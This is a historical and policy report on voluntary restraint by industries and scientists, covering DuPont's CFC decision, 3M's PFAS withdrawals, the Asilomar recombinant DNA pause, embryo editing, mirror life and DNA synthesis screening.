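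This is reasonable evidence that public pressure reduced pollution, but it doesn't separate the fear of law from other pressures, because states with many environmentalists may also have more demanding customers and neighbours. The 33/50 programme also can't explain all of the 40 percent fall in releases of the 17 chemicals between 1987 and 1992, because much of that period came before the programme began. Li and colleagues list four later studies that found it effective and three that found no such benefit.

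The public register may have contributed to the decline. Before its first figures appeared in June 1989, citizens had no easy way to find out what a plant released. Maxwell and colleagues cite research showing that companies lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day of publication, and that those with the largest losses later cut their emissions more than their competitors did. The law required companies to report their emissions but not to reduce them.

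### Whether Responsible Care held back the law

Some companies used Responsible Care as an argument against doing more. Maxwell and colleagues cite a 1990 report that Union Carbide had cited its membership in the programme as a reason for refusing stricter environmental practices. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's draft cites a study that examined previously confidential association documents and concluded that the programme was a publicity effort to stave off regulation.

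If that was the aim, it succeeded only in part. The association's own figures show that regulation overtook most of the programme between 1988 and 2002. Those regulations might have come sooner or been stricter if the industry had done nothing, but no study has measured this. The programme may have had a clearer effect on enforcement, since members' plants received fewer planned safety inspections than other companies' plants, although they had more serious accidents.

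## Chemical makers abandon CFCs and PFAS

Outside Responsible Care, DuPont and 3M, two large American manufacturers, each gave up chemicals that they could still legally sell. In March 1988 DuPont announced that it would stop making chlorofluorocarbons (*CFCs*), which damage the ozone layer. In May 2000 3M announced that it would stop making PFOS and PFOA, which belong to *PFAS*, a large group of fluorinated chemicals that hardly break down in nature. DuPont acted six months after governments signed a treaty to limit CFCs worldwide, while 3M acted nine years before any treaty covered PFOS. Comparing the two cases gives a rough idea of how much of an activity moves to rivals when one company gives it up, and what changes when a treaty binds the rivals too.

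### DuPont's promise

CFCs were cheap and non-toxic, so they were widely used in refrigerators, aerosol sprays, insulating foam and electronics cleaning. By the mid-1970s DuPont had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. In 1974 two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift into the stratosphere and release chlorine there. Chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many molecules of the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet radiation.

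No law restricted CFCs when DuPont promised to stop making them "if credible research demonstrated a significant threat to health or the environment" (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997, *There's Money in the Air*). The promise depended on evidence and not on what rivals did, but DuPont reserved the right to decide when the evidence was good enough. Meanwhile, it joined other companies in paying for research and asked Congress to wait two or three years for the results.

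In 1975, before federal agencies acted, Johnson Wax, a maker of household products, said it would remove CFCs from its aerosols. Other large customers followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk, and federal agencies then phased out most aerosol uses. European governments rejected this approach, so European producers went on selling CFCs for sprays. Maxwell and Briscoe report an estimate that DuPont and other American makers lost 20 percent of the world market because of the American ban. The ban also left them with too much capacity, and CFC prices did not rise in real terms for more than a decade.

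When the EPA proposed in 1980 to extend the restrictions to other uses, DuPont helped organise an alliance of producers and users to resist. The pressure soon eased, as the National Academy of Sciences estimated in new reports that the likely ozone loss was 2 to 4 percent, far below earlier estimates, and the Reagan administration had little interest in further rules. DuPont then stopped funding its research into substitutes. It had already identified several, and in 1980 it patented a process for making the leading one, HFC-134a, according to Dialogue Earth. But the substitutes cost more, and customers would not pay extra while they could still buy CFCs.

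### DuPont changes sides

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Nobody had predicted it, and scientists argued about whether chlorine or some natural process had caused it. The following June two DuPont scientists modelled what would happen if CFC production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario.

In September 1986 DuPont announced its support for worldwide limits on CFCs. In its position statement, the company still maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger, but conceded that nobody could specify a safe rate of growth. It argued that "only cooperative action among countries will be effective", and said that substitutes could reach the market in volume in about five years if companies had the right incentives.

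Governments signed the Montreal Protocol a year later. It required members to cut CFC use by roughly half and restricted trade with countries that did not join, so a producer could not escape the limits by moving to one of those countries and selling back to members. DuPont supported the treaty, but only after American officials assured it that the terms would not give European producers an advantage.

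In February 1988 three senators asked DuPont to stop making CFCs, according to the chronology *Additional Dates of Interest*. DuPont's chairman, Richard Heckert, refused on 4 March. His letter, quoted in Greenpeace's critical case study *Du Pont*, reaffirmed the company's 1975 promise but denied that the evidence called for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". Later that month the Ozone Trends Panel, an international group of scientists, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already fallen by 1.7 to 3 percent. Within a week DuPont's senior managers decided to end production entirely. The Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* noted that they gave no timetable.

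DuPont said it had decided on the science alone. One executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. The timing supports this account, since little besides the science changed between the refusal and the reversal. But the account does not explain why DuPont changed its policy in 1986, when the cause of the Antarctic ozone hole was still in dispute.

Maxwell and Briscoe think the 1986 decision was the important one, and they attribute it to DuPont's commercial interests. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity. DuPont expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few companies had the expertise to make them. Buyers could absorb the increase because CFCs were a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But a company that switched alone would have lost its customers to rivals still selling the cheaper product, so DuPont needed a law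 that applied to everyone. It also expected that if it did nothing, the United States would impose strict rules that bound DuPont but not its European competitors.

The commercial explanation is persuasive, because DuPont had known of substitutes since the 1970s and had shelved them when the threat of regulation receded. Substitutes made a phase-out affordable, and potentially profitable if a treaty took effect. The March 1988 findings probably influenced the timing of DuPont's announcement more than the decision to make one. A manager at its British rival ICI said it had long been clear that CFCs would eventually disappear, and DuPont's head of external affairs had warned colleagues that another producer might announce first and take the credit.

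The law soon went further than DuPont's promise. In June 1990 governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and the United States later moved its deadline up to the end of 1995, after DuPont encouraged the EPA to move faster. DuPont's profits were less secure than it had hoped, because Congress taxed the windfall from scarce CFCs and limited some substitutes, while electronics firms switched to water-based cleaning or found ways to avoid cleaning.

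### 3M stops making PFOS

3M, the only American manufacturer of PFOS, had sold products based on it for nearly 40 years, including Scotchgard stain repellents and firefighting foams. *PFAS Reductions and Alternative PFAS Formulations*, a guide from the state regulators' coalition ITRC, puts 3M's share of world production of PFOS and related chemicals at 80 to 90 percent. On 16 May 2000, 3M announced that it would leave the business, mostly by the end of the year. The decision surprised many in the industry, according to *3M and the Withdrawal of PFOS* (Higgins, 2003).

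*Phaseout of PFOS* (Auer, 2000), an email that an EPA official sent to other governments that day, shows what the regulator knew. Researchers had found PFOS in blood-bank samples and in wildlife across the United States. The human body took an estimated four years to eliminate half of it. In a rat study, offspring died after birth, and at a lower dose the deaths appeared in the second generation, which was very unusual. The EPA's first calculations suggested that exposure might be unacceptably high for workers and possibly for the general public, although the agency had not yet reviewed much of the data.

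Most of this information came from 3M, which had begun a large research effort several years earlier after finding the chemical in human blood. The company disputed whether the rat deaths were relevant to people. The EPA did not expect imminent harm from consumer products but wanted PFOS eliminated in the long run. It had no quick way to require this, and Auer wrote that regulation "would have been difficult and time consuming at best". 3M therefore did much more than the law required, but it did so after negotiating with a regulator that had made its view clear.

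The phase-out cost 3M relatively little. The products brought in about 2 percent of its nearly $16 billion in annual sales, or some $320 million, and the company expected a one-off charge of $200 million. According to edie's *Phase-out of POP-like chemical turns spotlight on fluorocarbons*, 3M's shares rose by more than $4 on the day. In 2002 the EPA issued two rules limiting new production and imports of PFOS-type chemicals, so that another company could not simply take 3M's place in the American market.

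Nothing comparable protected 3M's decision to stop making PFOA. DuPont had bought PFOA from 3M for decades to make Teflon, and when 3M withdrew, DuPont began making its own in Fayetteville, North Carolina, in 2002. Production therefore continued in the same country, under the same regulator.

### Eight companies agree to stop

In January 2006 the EPA asked eight large companies to cut PFOA and related chemicals in their emissions and products by 95 percent by 2010, and to work towards eliminating them by 2015. All eight (Arkema, Asahi, Ciba, Clariant, Daikin, DuPont, Solvay Solexis and 3M's subsidiary Dyneon) had agreed by 1 March. The programme was voluntary, but because the main Western and Japanese producers joined together, none of them had to fear being undercut by another that kept using the old chemicals.

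Each company reported its progress every year, usually against a baseline of 2000. Four met the first target on time, according to the EPA. EPA's *2010/2015 PFOA Stewardship Program* gives figures from about two years before the final deadline. DuPont reported that it had cut its American emissions of PFOA by 99.8 percent, to 90 kilograms a year. Arkema reported a cut of 91 percent and still released between 500 and 2,000 kilograms. All eight companies eventually reported that they had met the goals, according to EPA's *Fact Sheet*. The companies supplied the figures themselves and kept some details confidential.

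Before the deadline, the EPA cited some independent evidence of improvement, a 41 percent fall in human blood levels measured by the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. 3M's earlier withdrawal must account for part of that fall, so the figure does not measure what the agreement achieved. At the same time, the EPA proposed a rule requiring review before the abandoned chemicals could return to the market. The agreement bound only the eight companies, so others could still make or import PFOA.

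### Lawsuits and a second withdrawal

In December 2022, 3M announced that it would stop all PFAS production by the end of 2025 and work to remove PFAS from its products by then. This was a bigger sacrifice than its first phase-out, since the business brought in about $1.3 billion a year. 3M (2022) cited tightening regulation and stakeholders' changing expectations, while its chief executive maintained that PFAS "can be safely made and used".

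3M did not mention lawsuits among its main reasons, but they had been accumulating for years. According to Fortune (2022), the withdrawal it announced in 2000 had set off some 2,000 lawsuits, which could cost the company billions of dollars. In 2017 DuPont and Chemours, which had taken over DuPont's Teflon business, agreed to pay $670 million to settle claims by about 3,500 people in Ohio. The companies faced liability even though much of the conduct at issue had broken no specific limit on PFAS.

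Liability gives a manufacturer a reason to stop production, because each additional year can create new claims, but stopping does not cancel the old ones. If Fortune is right that the first withdrawal set off the lawsuits, stopping may even have made 3M's position worse by drawing attention to the harm. A company facing that risk has reason to stop quietly, or to keep denying that its product is dangerous. Fear of lawsuits also affects companies with American customers and assets most, and manufacturers that American courts cannot easily reach much less.

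3M kept the manufacturing part of its promise. It says it stopped making PFAS at the end of 2025, and The Minnesota Star Tribune's *3M ends PFAS manufacturing on schedule* (2026) reported the same. But it still expects to use PFAS bought from other companies in some of its products. The campaign group ChemSec, in *3M promised to phase out PFAS by the end of 2025* (2026), counts thousands of 3M products that contain PFAS. Where 3M now buys PFAS that it used to make, production has moved to its suppliers.

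### How much moved to rivals

Rivals can gain market share without replacing the production that other companies give up. European producers had a larger share of the CFC market after the American aerosol ban, but DuPont's 1986 statement shows that world production fell and stayed below its 1974 peak through 1983. CFCs were expensive to transport relative to their price, so companies made them close to their customers. The Europeans seem mostly to have kept their existing sales while American demand shrank. World output returned to its old level by 1986, mainly because demand grew for refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam.

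The growth of PFOS production in China looks more like displacement. Song, Mei and colleagues (2026) report in *Highly Resolved Life Cycle Emissions of Per- and Polyfluoroalkyl Substances (PFAS)* that Chinese output was negligible before 2000 and surged after 3M withdrew. They estimate that China's PFOS emissions rose more than 18-fold between 2000 and 2009, to 156 tonnes a year (plausible range 21 to 569). Three-quarters of the PFOS China released between 1985 and 2023 went into water.

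Even so, China probably replaced only a fraction of what 3M gave up. Song and colleagues put total Chinese production from 1985 to 2023 at 3,601 tonnes, which would average 157 tonnes a year if all of it had come after 2000. In his 2000 email, Auer put annual production of the PFOS family at under 5,000 tonnes. Even if the true figure was only 1,000, Chinese production would have replaced less than a sixth of it in an average year. The comparison is rough, because Auer counted a whole family of chemicals and gave only an upper limit, and Chinese production in its peak years was well above the average. China also exported only about 16 percent of its PFOS. Much of the rest went to its own metal-plating and textile industries, which would have wanted the chemical whether or not 3M was still selling it.

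More of the PFOA emissions seem to have moved abroad. Manufacturers use PFOA to make fluoropolymers such as Teflon, and demand for them kept growing. China's output of the main fluoropolymer rose from about 1,000 tonnes in 1985 to 52,000 in 2010, and its PFOA emissions reached 47.5 tonnes in 2009, as the eight companies approached their first target. *POPE* (Simon, Ramacher and colleagues, 2026) also shows American emissions falling after 2000 while fluoropolymer production shifted mainly to China. *Global emission inventories for C4-C14 perfluoroalkyl carboxylic acid (PFCA) homologues* (2014) estimates that world emissions of PFOA and its relatives fell after 2002 and then rose again before 2012. Its high and low estimates differ by a factor of about eight, so nobody can say how much of the original reduction lasted.

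Some production moved to other chemicals rather than to other companies. Chemours replaced PFOA with GenX, another PFAS. *Increasing Accumulation of Perfluorocarboxylate Contaminants Revealed in an Antarctic Firn Core (1958–2017)* reports that PFOA deposits in Antarctic snow fell between 2000 and 2003, but that deposits of a shorter-chain relative then rose rapidly. DuPont's HFC-134a does not deplete the ozone layer, but it is a powerful greenhouse gas.

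Chinese emissions began to fall once international rules applied there. The Stockholm Convention, a treaty on long-lasting pollutants, added PFOS to its list in 2009 and PFOA in 2019. China restricted PFOS from 2014 and banned both chemicals at the end of 2023. Song and colleagues estimate that PFOS emissions had fallen to 70 tonnes by then. *Spatiotemporal inventory of PFOS and PFOA in China’s air, water and soil* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much steeper drop in PFOS, from 49 tonnes in 2016 to 5 in 2021, and an almost complete end to PFOA emissions. It leaves out many consumer products, which may explain part of the difference between the two estimates. *Spatiotemporal Trend of PFAS in Estuarine Sediments* also supports a decline. In one dated core of mud from a Chinese estuary, PFOS peaked around 2013 and had fallen by four-fifths about four years later.

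None of these studies separates the effect of the convention from that of better technology. Ouyang and colleagues note that factories were also adopting other processing aids and recycling PFOA. But the convention gave the Chinese government a reason to make producers stop, which they had no reason to do when 3M withdrew.

The Montreal Protocol covered rivals much sooner. Falkner (2005) considers the original treaty only a partial solution that later revisions made effective. The London revision mattered most for displacement, because CFC use was growing fast in developing countries, which might have refused to join. Industrialised countries set up a fund to help developing countries pay for the switch. Demand for the two main CFCs fell faster than DuPont had expected. By 2002, atmospheric levels of some ozone-depleting gases were slowly declining from a peak in 1992–94, although others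 were still increasing.

CFCs were also an easier problem than PFAS because fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated production, and most of them expected to profit from the substitutes. But the timing of regulation mattered too. DuPont's competitors already faced limits when it announced its withdrawal, while producers outside the United States had nine years to expand between 3M's announcement and the listing of PFOS.

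## Biologists pause their own research, from Asilomar to mirror life

In July 1974, eleven American scientists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain genetic experiments, including some they could have done themselves. The experiments were legal, and the scientists acted before anyone had observed harm from them, whereas DuPont and 3M gave up their chemicals after researchers had found ozone loss or contaminated blood.

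The experiments used *recombinant DNA*, a technique first reported in 1972 for moving genes from one species into the cells of another. Many bacteria contain small loops of DNA, called plasmids, separate from their main DNA. Researchers cut a plasmid open with an enzyme, join it to a piece of DNA from another species, such as a frog, and put the enlarged loop back into a bacterium. Whenever the bacterium divides, each daughter cell gets a copy. The foreign DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the total, according to Talbot's *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, so the bacterium is nearly unchanged. But the new gene can make it produce something useful, such as human insulin.

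### The letter of 1974

Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, first tried restraint on his own. In about 1972 he gave up a plan to put genes from a tumour virus into bacteria. Two years later he learned that other scientists were requesting plasmids for the same experiment. "I was really shocked," he recalled in Time's *Doomsday*.

Scientists at a 1973 conference had already asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the academy chose Berg to lead a committee. In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. The committee worried because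 the usual laboratory bacterium, *E. coli*, also lives in the human gut and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease. For experiments with other animal DNA, it asked researchers only to think carefully before going ahead.

The committee also proposed a way to end the pause. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the government agency that paid for most of this research, would appoint advisers to study the hazards and write guidelines. Scientists from around the world would meet early in 1975 to discuss them. Berg and his colleagues admitted that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated" and that worthwhile experiments might suffer.

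Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* reports that everyone observed the pause. No inspector was checking, so this means only that no breach came to light.

### Asilomar and the guidelines

In February 1975, 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California, with journalists watching. They recommended that most experiments go ahead with precautions that matched the estimated risk. These included *physical containment*, which meant safer laboratories and equipment, and *biological containment*, a newer idea, which meant using microbes too weak to survive outside the laboratory.

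The NIH's advisers held their first meeting the day after the conference, and the agency issued its guidelines on 23 June 1976. The guidelines banned some experiments and assigned the rest to four levels of physical containment. The lowest level resembled an ordinary hospital laboratory, while at the highest, scientists worked through gloves fitted into airtight cabinets.

Donald Fredrickson, who was director of the NIH at the time, writes in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that the voluntary agreements made at Asilomar were by then "losing their hold on the scientists". This worried him enough that he issued the guidelines before finishing an environmental impact statement, although he knew that opponents could accuse the agency of breaking environmental law.

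The guidelines were a condition of NIH funding, not a law. Other federal agencies soon adopted them for the research they supported, but a company spending its own money could legally ignore them. Compliance was imperfect even among academics. In 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, trying to clone the insulin gene inadvertently broke the guidelines, then repeated the work with an approved plasmid. They did not mention the breach when they announced their success.

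### Congress fails to act and companies comply

In July 1976 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits urged President Gerald Ford to find ways to apply the guidelines to everyone. A committee of federal agencies concluded the next year that this would require a new law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills in 1977 by Talbot's count, and more than 100 witnesses testified. Some bills would have licensed laboratories, and others would have stopped the research until someone had assessed the risks. One bill in each chamber got through committee, but neither reached a vote of the full House or Senate. A milder bill in 1980 would have required researchers outside the guidelines only to notify the government of their work. Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, records that Congress took no action on it either.

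Supporters of legislation disagreed about whether federal rules should override stricter local ones, and scientists lobbied hard against the bills. The case for a law also weakened in June 1977, when experts meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, agreed that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was harmless and that recombinant DNA could not turn it into a cause of disease.

Several cities and states did pass laws, so the legal minimum came to depend on a laboratory's location. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology halted their riskier experiments at the city council's request while a citizens' board studied the matter. The board included a nurse, a social worker and the owner of a heating oil business, and none of its members had known anything about recombinant DNA. After hearing more than 75 hours of testimony, the board recommended letting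 the research proceed under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions. The council agreed in February 1977. New York State, Maryland and several other towns also made the guidelines compulsory.

Most companies followed the guidelines voluntarily. In January 1980 the NIH added a procedure that let them register experiments and have the agency check the membership of their safety committees, with protection for their trade secrets. By 1983, 51 companies had registered committees. Some also asked the NIH for permission to grow recombinant bacteria, including those that made insulin and growth hormone, in batches of more than ten litres, although only federally funded researchers needed approval.

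The companies had several likely reasons to cooperate. Congress had recently considered regulating them, and NIH approval would have been useful evidence of care if an accident led to a lawsuit. Following the guidelines was also getting cheaper. The NIH learned much more about who sat on a company's safety committee than about what happened in its laboratories, so the registrations are weaker evidence of restraint than they seem.

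### The rules loosen

Fredrickson thought the guidelines needed revision within six months of their publication. The molecular biologists who wrote them had consulted too few experts on infection, who would have known how unlikely the standard strain was to cause an epidemic. But the guidelines included no procedure for changing them, and the first revision took two and a half years. It lowered the containment levels for many experiments, exempted others and let anyone propose further changes.

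After that, the NIH amended the guidelines about every three months. In January 1980 it relaxed the rules for some experiments with the standard strain, which about 80 percent of studies used, and in July 1981 it exempted research with that strain. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, proposed in 1981 to turn the guidelines into a voluntary code with no penalties. The advisers voted 17 to 3 to keep them compulsory for institutions that received NIH money. In June 1982 they also declined to add a ban on using recombinant DNA for biological weapons, because they thought the 1972 convention, which the Soviet Union was secretly violating, already covered it.

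By 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant organisms without any demonstrated harm. Precautions might explain some of this record, but most research had been exempt for two years by then. The scientists of 1974 had probably overestimated the danger. That doesn't make the pause a mistake, since they had little evidence at the time and paused partly to get some.

### Why the pause held

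The pause lasted about seven months, from the letter to Asilomar, in conditions that few other technologies share. Only a few groups could do the experiments, and they often had to ask colleagues for materials. Berg's circle learned of the planned tumour virus work through such a request. The signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had helped develop the technique, so they were pausing their own work as well as asking rivals to stop.

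A scientist who ignored the letter also stood to gain little. Academic biologists get credit by publishing, so claiming credit for a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. They would then have needed grants from the NIH, which was about to write the rules, and the agency did not have to threaten researchers for them to see this. A company can profit from a secret process and an army can use a secret weapon, so neither faces the same risk of exposing itself.

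The committee also asked for little. It named two types of experiment to pause, left most of the field open and set a date for the meeting that would decide what came next. No laboratory would fall behind if they all waited, which resembles the assurance game. A public letter signed by the field's leaders gave each laboratory good reason to expect the others to hold back. Berg had no such assurance when he showed restraint earlier. But the Asilomar agreements were already weakening a year after the meeting, so the pause might not have lasted much longer without a funder to turn it into rules.

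### Who got to decide

Critics argue that Asilomar kept the public out of a decision that affected everyone, and that scientists regulated themselves to avoid regulation by law. Fredrickson's own account supports much of this. When he told the chairman of the NIH's advisers that he wanted a public hearing on their draft, the chairman returned to his colleagues with his shoulders drooping, and many scientists resented his decision to hold one. The advisory committee at first consisted of 14 scientists and had no lay members until 1976, when a professor of government and a bioethicist joined.

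The charge about law is fair for the later period. Nobody had introduced a bill when Berg's committee wrote its letter, but by 1976 local activists were threatening to get the research regulated or banned, which was partly why Fredrickson wanted guidelines quickly. The scientists who lobbied Congress in 1977 could point to those guidelines as a working alternative to legislation. This looks like self-regulation meant to pre-empt law, although the rules were far stricter than those of Responsible Care, and a government agency could enforce them against most of the field.

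Defenders reply that the scientists produced rules quickly and that people respected them. The guidelines appeared less than two years after the letter, and other agencies, local governments and companies then adopted them. Congress debated for longer without passing legislation. The Cambridge board, made up of seven or eight residents with no stake in the research, chose nearly the same rules, so the scientists' judgement seems to have been acceptable to at least one informed group of citizens. But the process was narrow, and the missing experts on infection could have told the scientists that some of their precautions were unnecessary. The 1978 revision enlarged the committee to 25 members and reserved at least six places for people with knowledge of fields such as law, public attitudes and the environment.

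### Bird flu, 2012–13

Influenza researchers later tried a similar pause. On 20 January 2012, 39 of them announced a 60-day halt to experiments that might make the H5N1 bird flu virus spread more easily among mammals. H5N1 rarely infects people, but it has killed about half of those known to have caught it. The halt lasted until January 2013, about ten months longer than planned, because governments needed more time to decide on safety conditions. Even then, the researchers agreed that work in the United States or with American funding should wait for the US government's rules, which came a month later.

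This field was also small and depended on public money. But the two leading teams had already finished their most controversial experiments when they stopped, so they gave up less than the word "halt" suggests. Reagan had criticized the Soviet test moratorium on the same grounds. In October 2014 the American government went further and suspended its funding for some experiments of this kind on influenza and two coronaviruses, which did not require the researchers' consent. It lifted the suspension in December 2017.

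### Edited embryos

Gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point in the genome, has proved much harder for scientists to restrain. A child born from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington said it would be irresponsible to create such a child until scientists had settled the safety questions and society broadly agreed. They set no date for a decision. In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls from embryos edited to resist HIV. A Chinese court later sentenced him to three years in prison for illegal medical practice. Eighteen scientists and ethicists called in March 2019 for governments to commit to a moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, but governments never jointly adopted it.

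For about a decade, the US Congress has attached a clause to its annual spending bills that stops the Food and Drug Administration from considering proposals to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) explains that this effectively makes such a pregnancy illegal. An American company that edits embryos only in the laboratory is therefore obeying the law, and its decision not to create a baby is little evidence of voluntary restraint. But Congress has to renew the clause every year, and some companies want it changed.

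Several start-ups are working towards gene-edited babies. NPR (2025) described Manhattan Project, later Manhattan Genomics, as the first to announce this aim publicly. Manhattan Genomics closed in March 2026 after its founders fell out, and one of them, Cathy Tie, started Origin Genomics, which promises to work only in the United States and under independent ethical oversight. The Center for Genetics and Society, which campaigns against the technology, reports in *Serial Entrepreneur and “Frankenstein’s” Ex Launches (Another) New Germline Editing Startup* that Tie sees state "Right to Try" laws as a way around the federal ban. By September, Origin Genomics was still testing its methods on cells, according to Stein (2026) in *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe*.

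Another company, Preventive, has backing from Coinbase co-founder Brian Armstrong and the family office of OpenAI head Sam Altman. A reporter who had investigated the company told KQED that its executives had privately claimed to have found a willing couple. Its founder, Lucas Harrington, called this inaccurate and promised to do more laboratory research before any birth. Preventive has reportedly considered experiments in the United Arab Emirates. A third start-up, Bootstrap Bio, has discussed testing gene editing on adults in a lightly regulated zone of Honduras. None of the three is known to have started a pregnancy.

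Experts disagree about when embryo editing will be ready. At a 2025 meeting in California, the biologist Max Berry said that a well-funded group could probably implant edited embryos abroad within 12 to 24 months. Three professional organisations estimated that the necessary safety research would take "much more than a decade". Editing can change some of an embryo's cells and miss others, so testing a few cells cannot show that the rest are sound. *Scientists Concerned Latest Gene Editing of Human Embryos Could "Open the Floodgates"* (Tangermann, June 2026) reports new laboratory work on embryos at the single-cell stage and scientists' fears about where it might lead.

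The conditions that helped in 1974 are mostly missing. Private investors can pay for the work, so a public funder has little control over it, and a company can move to another country. Few patients would benefit medically, which gives companies a reason to seek customers who want taller or cleverer children. By one estimate, fewer than a dozen American births a year involve couples who are almost certain to pass a disorder on to every embryo. Patent holders retain some control. The Broad Institute in Massachusetts, which licenses several important editing tools, forbids licensees to use them for heritable changes in people. A licence can bind a private company that takes no public money, but only if the company needs those tools and operates where the patents apply.

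### Mirror life

The most recent call concerns mirror organisms, which nobody can yet make. Many biological molecules could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, and life on Earth uses mainly one form of each. A *mirror organism* would use the opposite forms throughout. Immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, which could then spread unchecked. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned of this danger in *Science* and urged others not to create such organisms, as CNRS Le journal's *Alerte à la biologie miroir* recounts. One of them, Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, had been working towards a mirror cell and gave up the project.

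As of late 2026, mirror life is still hypothetical. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein et al., 2026) estimates that it could be created in 10 to 30 years and describes policy discussions as only beginning. In June, some scientists were pressing for a ban or tight restrictions on the research, according to *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026). The synthetic biologist John Glass has said that "pretty much everyone agrees" that creating mirror life is a very bad idea.

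That agreement has required most biologists to give up very little so far, because they could not build a mirror organism if they tried. The harder choices are about the research that leads up to one. Individual mirror molecules may be useful as medicines, and Ireland (2026) reports in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* that preventing mirror life is proving more difficult than one might expect. In 1974 Berg's committee could name two types of experiment and leave the rest alone, but biologists who want to stop mirror life have to decide which useful experiments would bring mirror life too close. They then have to persuade the people doing those experiments to stop years before anyone could make a dangerous organism.

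## DNA synthesis companies screen their customers

Companies that make DNA to order have to decide which customers to supply. A customer sends a genetic sequence as text, and the company builds the matching molecule and ships it. Scientists depend on this service to develop medicines and vaccines, and the great majority of orders are harmless. But in 2002, researchers at the State University of New York at Stony Brook made infectious poliovirus from synthetic DNA, without starting from a live virus.

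Many companies make two checks that no law requires. In *sequence screening*, they compare an order with the genes of dangerous viruses, bacteria and toxins. In *customer screening*, they ask who is buying and why. They need both because a vaccine laboratory may have good reason to order the same DNA a terrorist would want.

The first comparison costs little because free screening software is available. SecureDNA, a project that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in 2019, gives its software away, as does an international body launched in 2024 after the World Economic Forum and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) had called for a shared tool. Staff are the expensive part, because an expert has to judge whether a flagged sequence is dangerous, and someone may then have to question the customer, who may not want to discuss confidential research.

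Screening costs don't fall when synthesis gets cheaper, so they take up a growing share of a company's spending, as IFP's *Preventing the Misuse of DNA Synthesis* points out. Suppose a gene costs $100 to supply, including $5 for screening (these numbers are invented). A rival that skips screening can charge 5 percent less. If better machines then cut the other costs from $95 to $20, the gene costs the rival $20 and the company that screens $25, so the rival can charge 20 percent less.

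### The consortium

In June 2006 a reporter for The Guardian ordered a short fragment of smallpox DNA for delivery to a London address. That summer seven companies formed a group to agree on security practices and lobby for sensible regulation. *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes a 2004 US law as an example of the kind of regulation they did not want. The law made unauthorised synthesis of the smallpox virus a crime carrying at least 25 years in prison. It defined the virus so broadly that the ban arguably covered the related virus used as a vaccine, and companies feared that an ordinary order could implicate them in a serious felony. The companies' group relied on volunteers and eventually became inactive.

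Five German companies formed a second group in 2007 and drafted a code under which human experts would review suspicious matches. In 2009 two of the largest manufacturers, GeneArt and DNA2.0, proposed a faster, cheaper method in which software would check orders against a selected list without human review. The journal Nature called the dispute a "standards war". Critics said the method was less effective than the screening many companies already did, and its supporters withdrew it within a few months.

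That November GeneArt and DNA2.0 joined Blue Heron Biotech, GenScript and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT) in founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium. Its protocol kept human reviewers. Members compare every order with public databases and a list of regulated pathogens, and an expert decides whether to accept a flagged order, investigate the customer further or refuse the order. Members also identify their customers and keep records for eight years. Since 2017 they have promised to supply DNA from regulated pathogens only to genuine laboratories doing legitimate research.

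The trade magazine GEN reported in 2009 that the consortium's five founders made 80 percent of all synthesised genes. That figure excludes shorter pieces of DNA, which were all that most suppliers sold at the time. The consortium had grown to 23 members by 2022, and *Competitive Compliance* (2026), a paper from the American Enterprise Institute, credits it with most of the world's gene synthesis capacity.

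The consortium has little power over its members. A company must show that it can screen before it joins. *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022), from EBRC, a network of engineering biologists, notes that the company never has to pass another test. The protocol covers sequences, customers, records, refused orders and compliance with regulations, but it sets no penalty for a member that ignores it. Responsible Care had the same weakness for more than a decade.

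### What the law required

No federal law has ever required American DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders, but other laws restrict what they may supply. The Federal Select Agent Program controls certain dangerous pathogens and toxins, along with some of the DNA that can produce them, and export rules cover some shipments abroad. A company that sends controlled DNA to an unauthorised customer can be liable. Some of the screening that the industry calls voluntary therefore helps companies avoid breaking these laws. Companies act voluntarily when they check every order and look for DNA that the law does not control.

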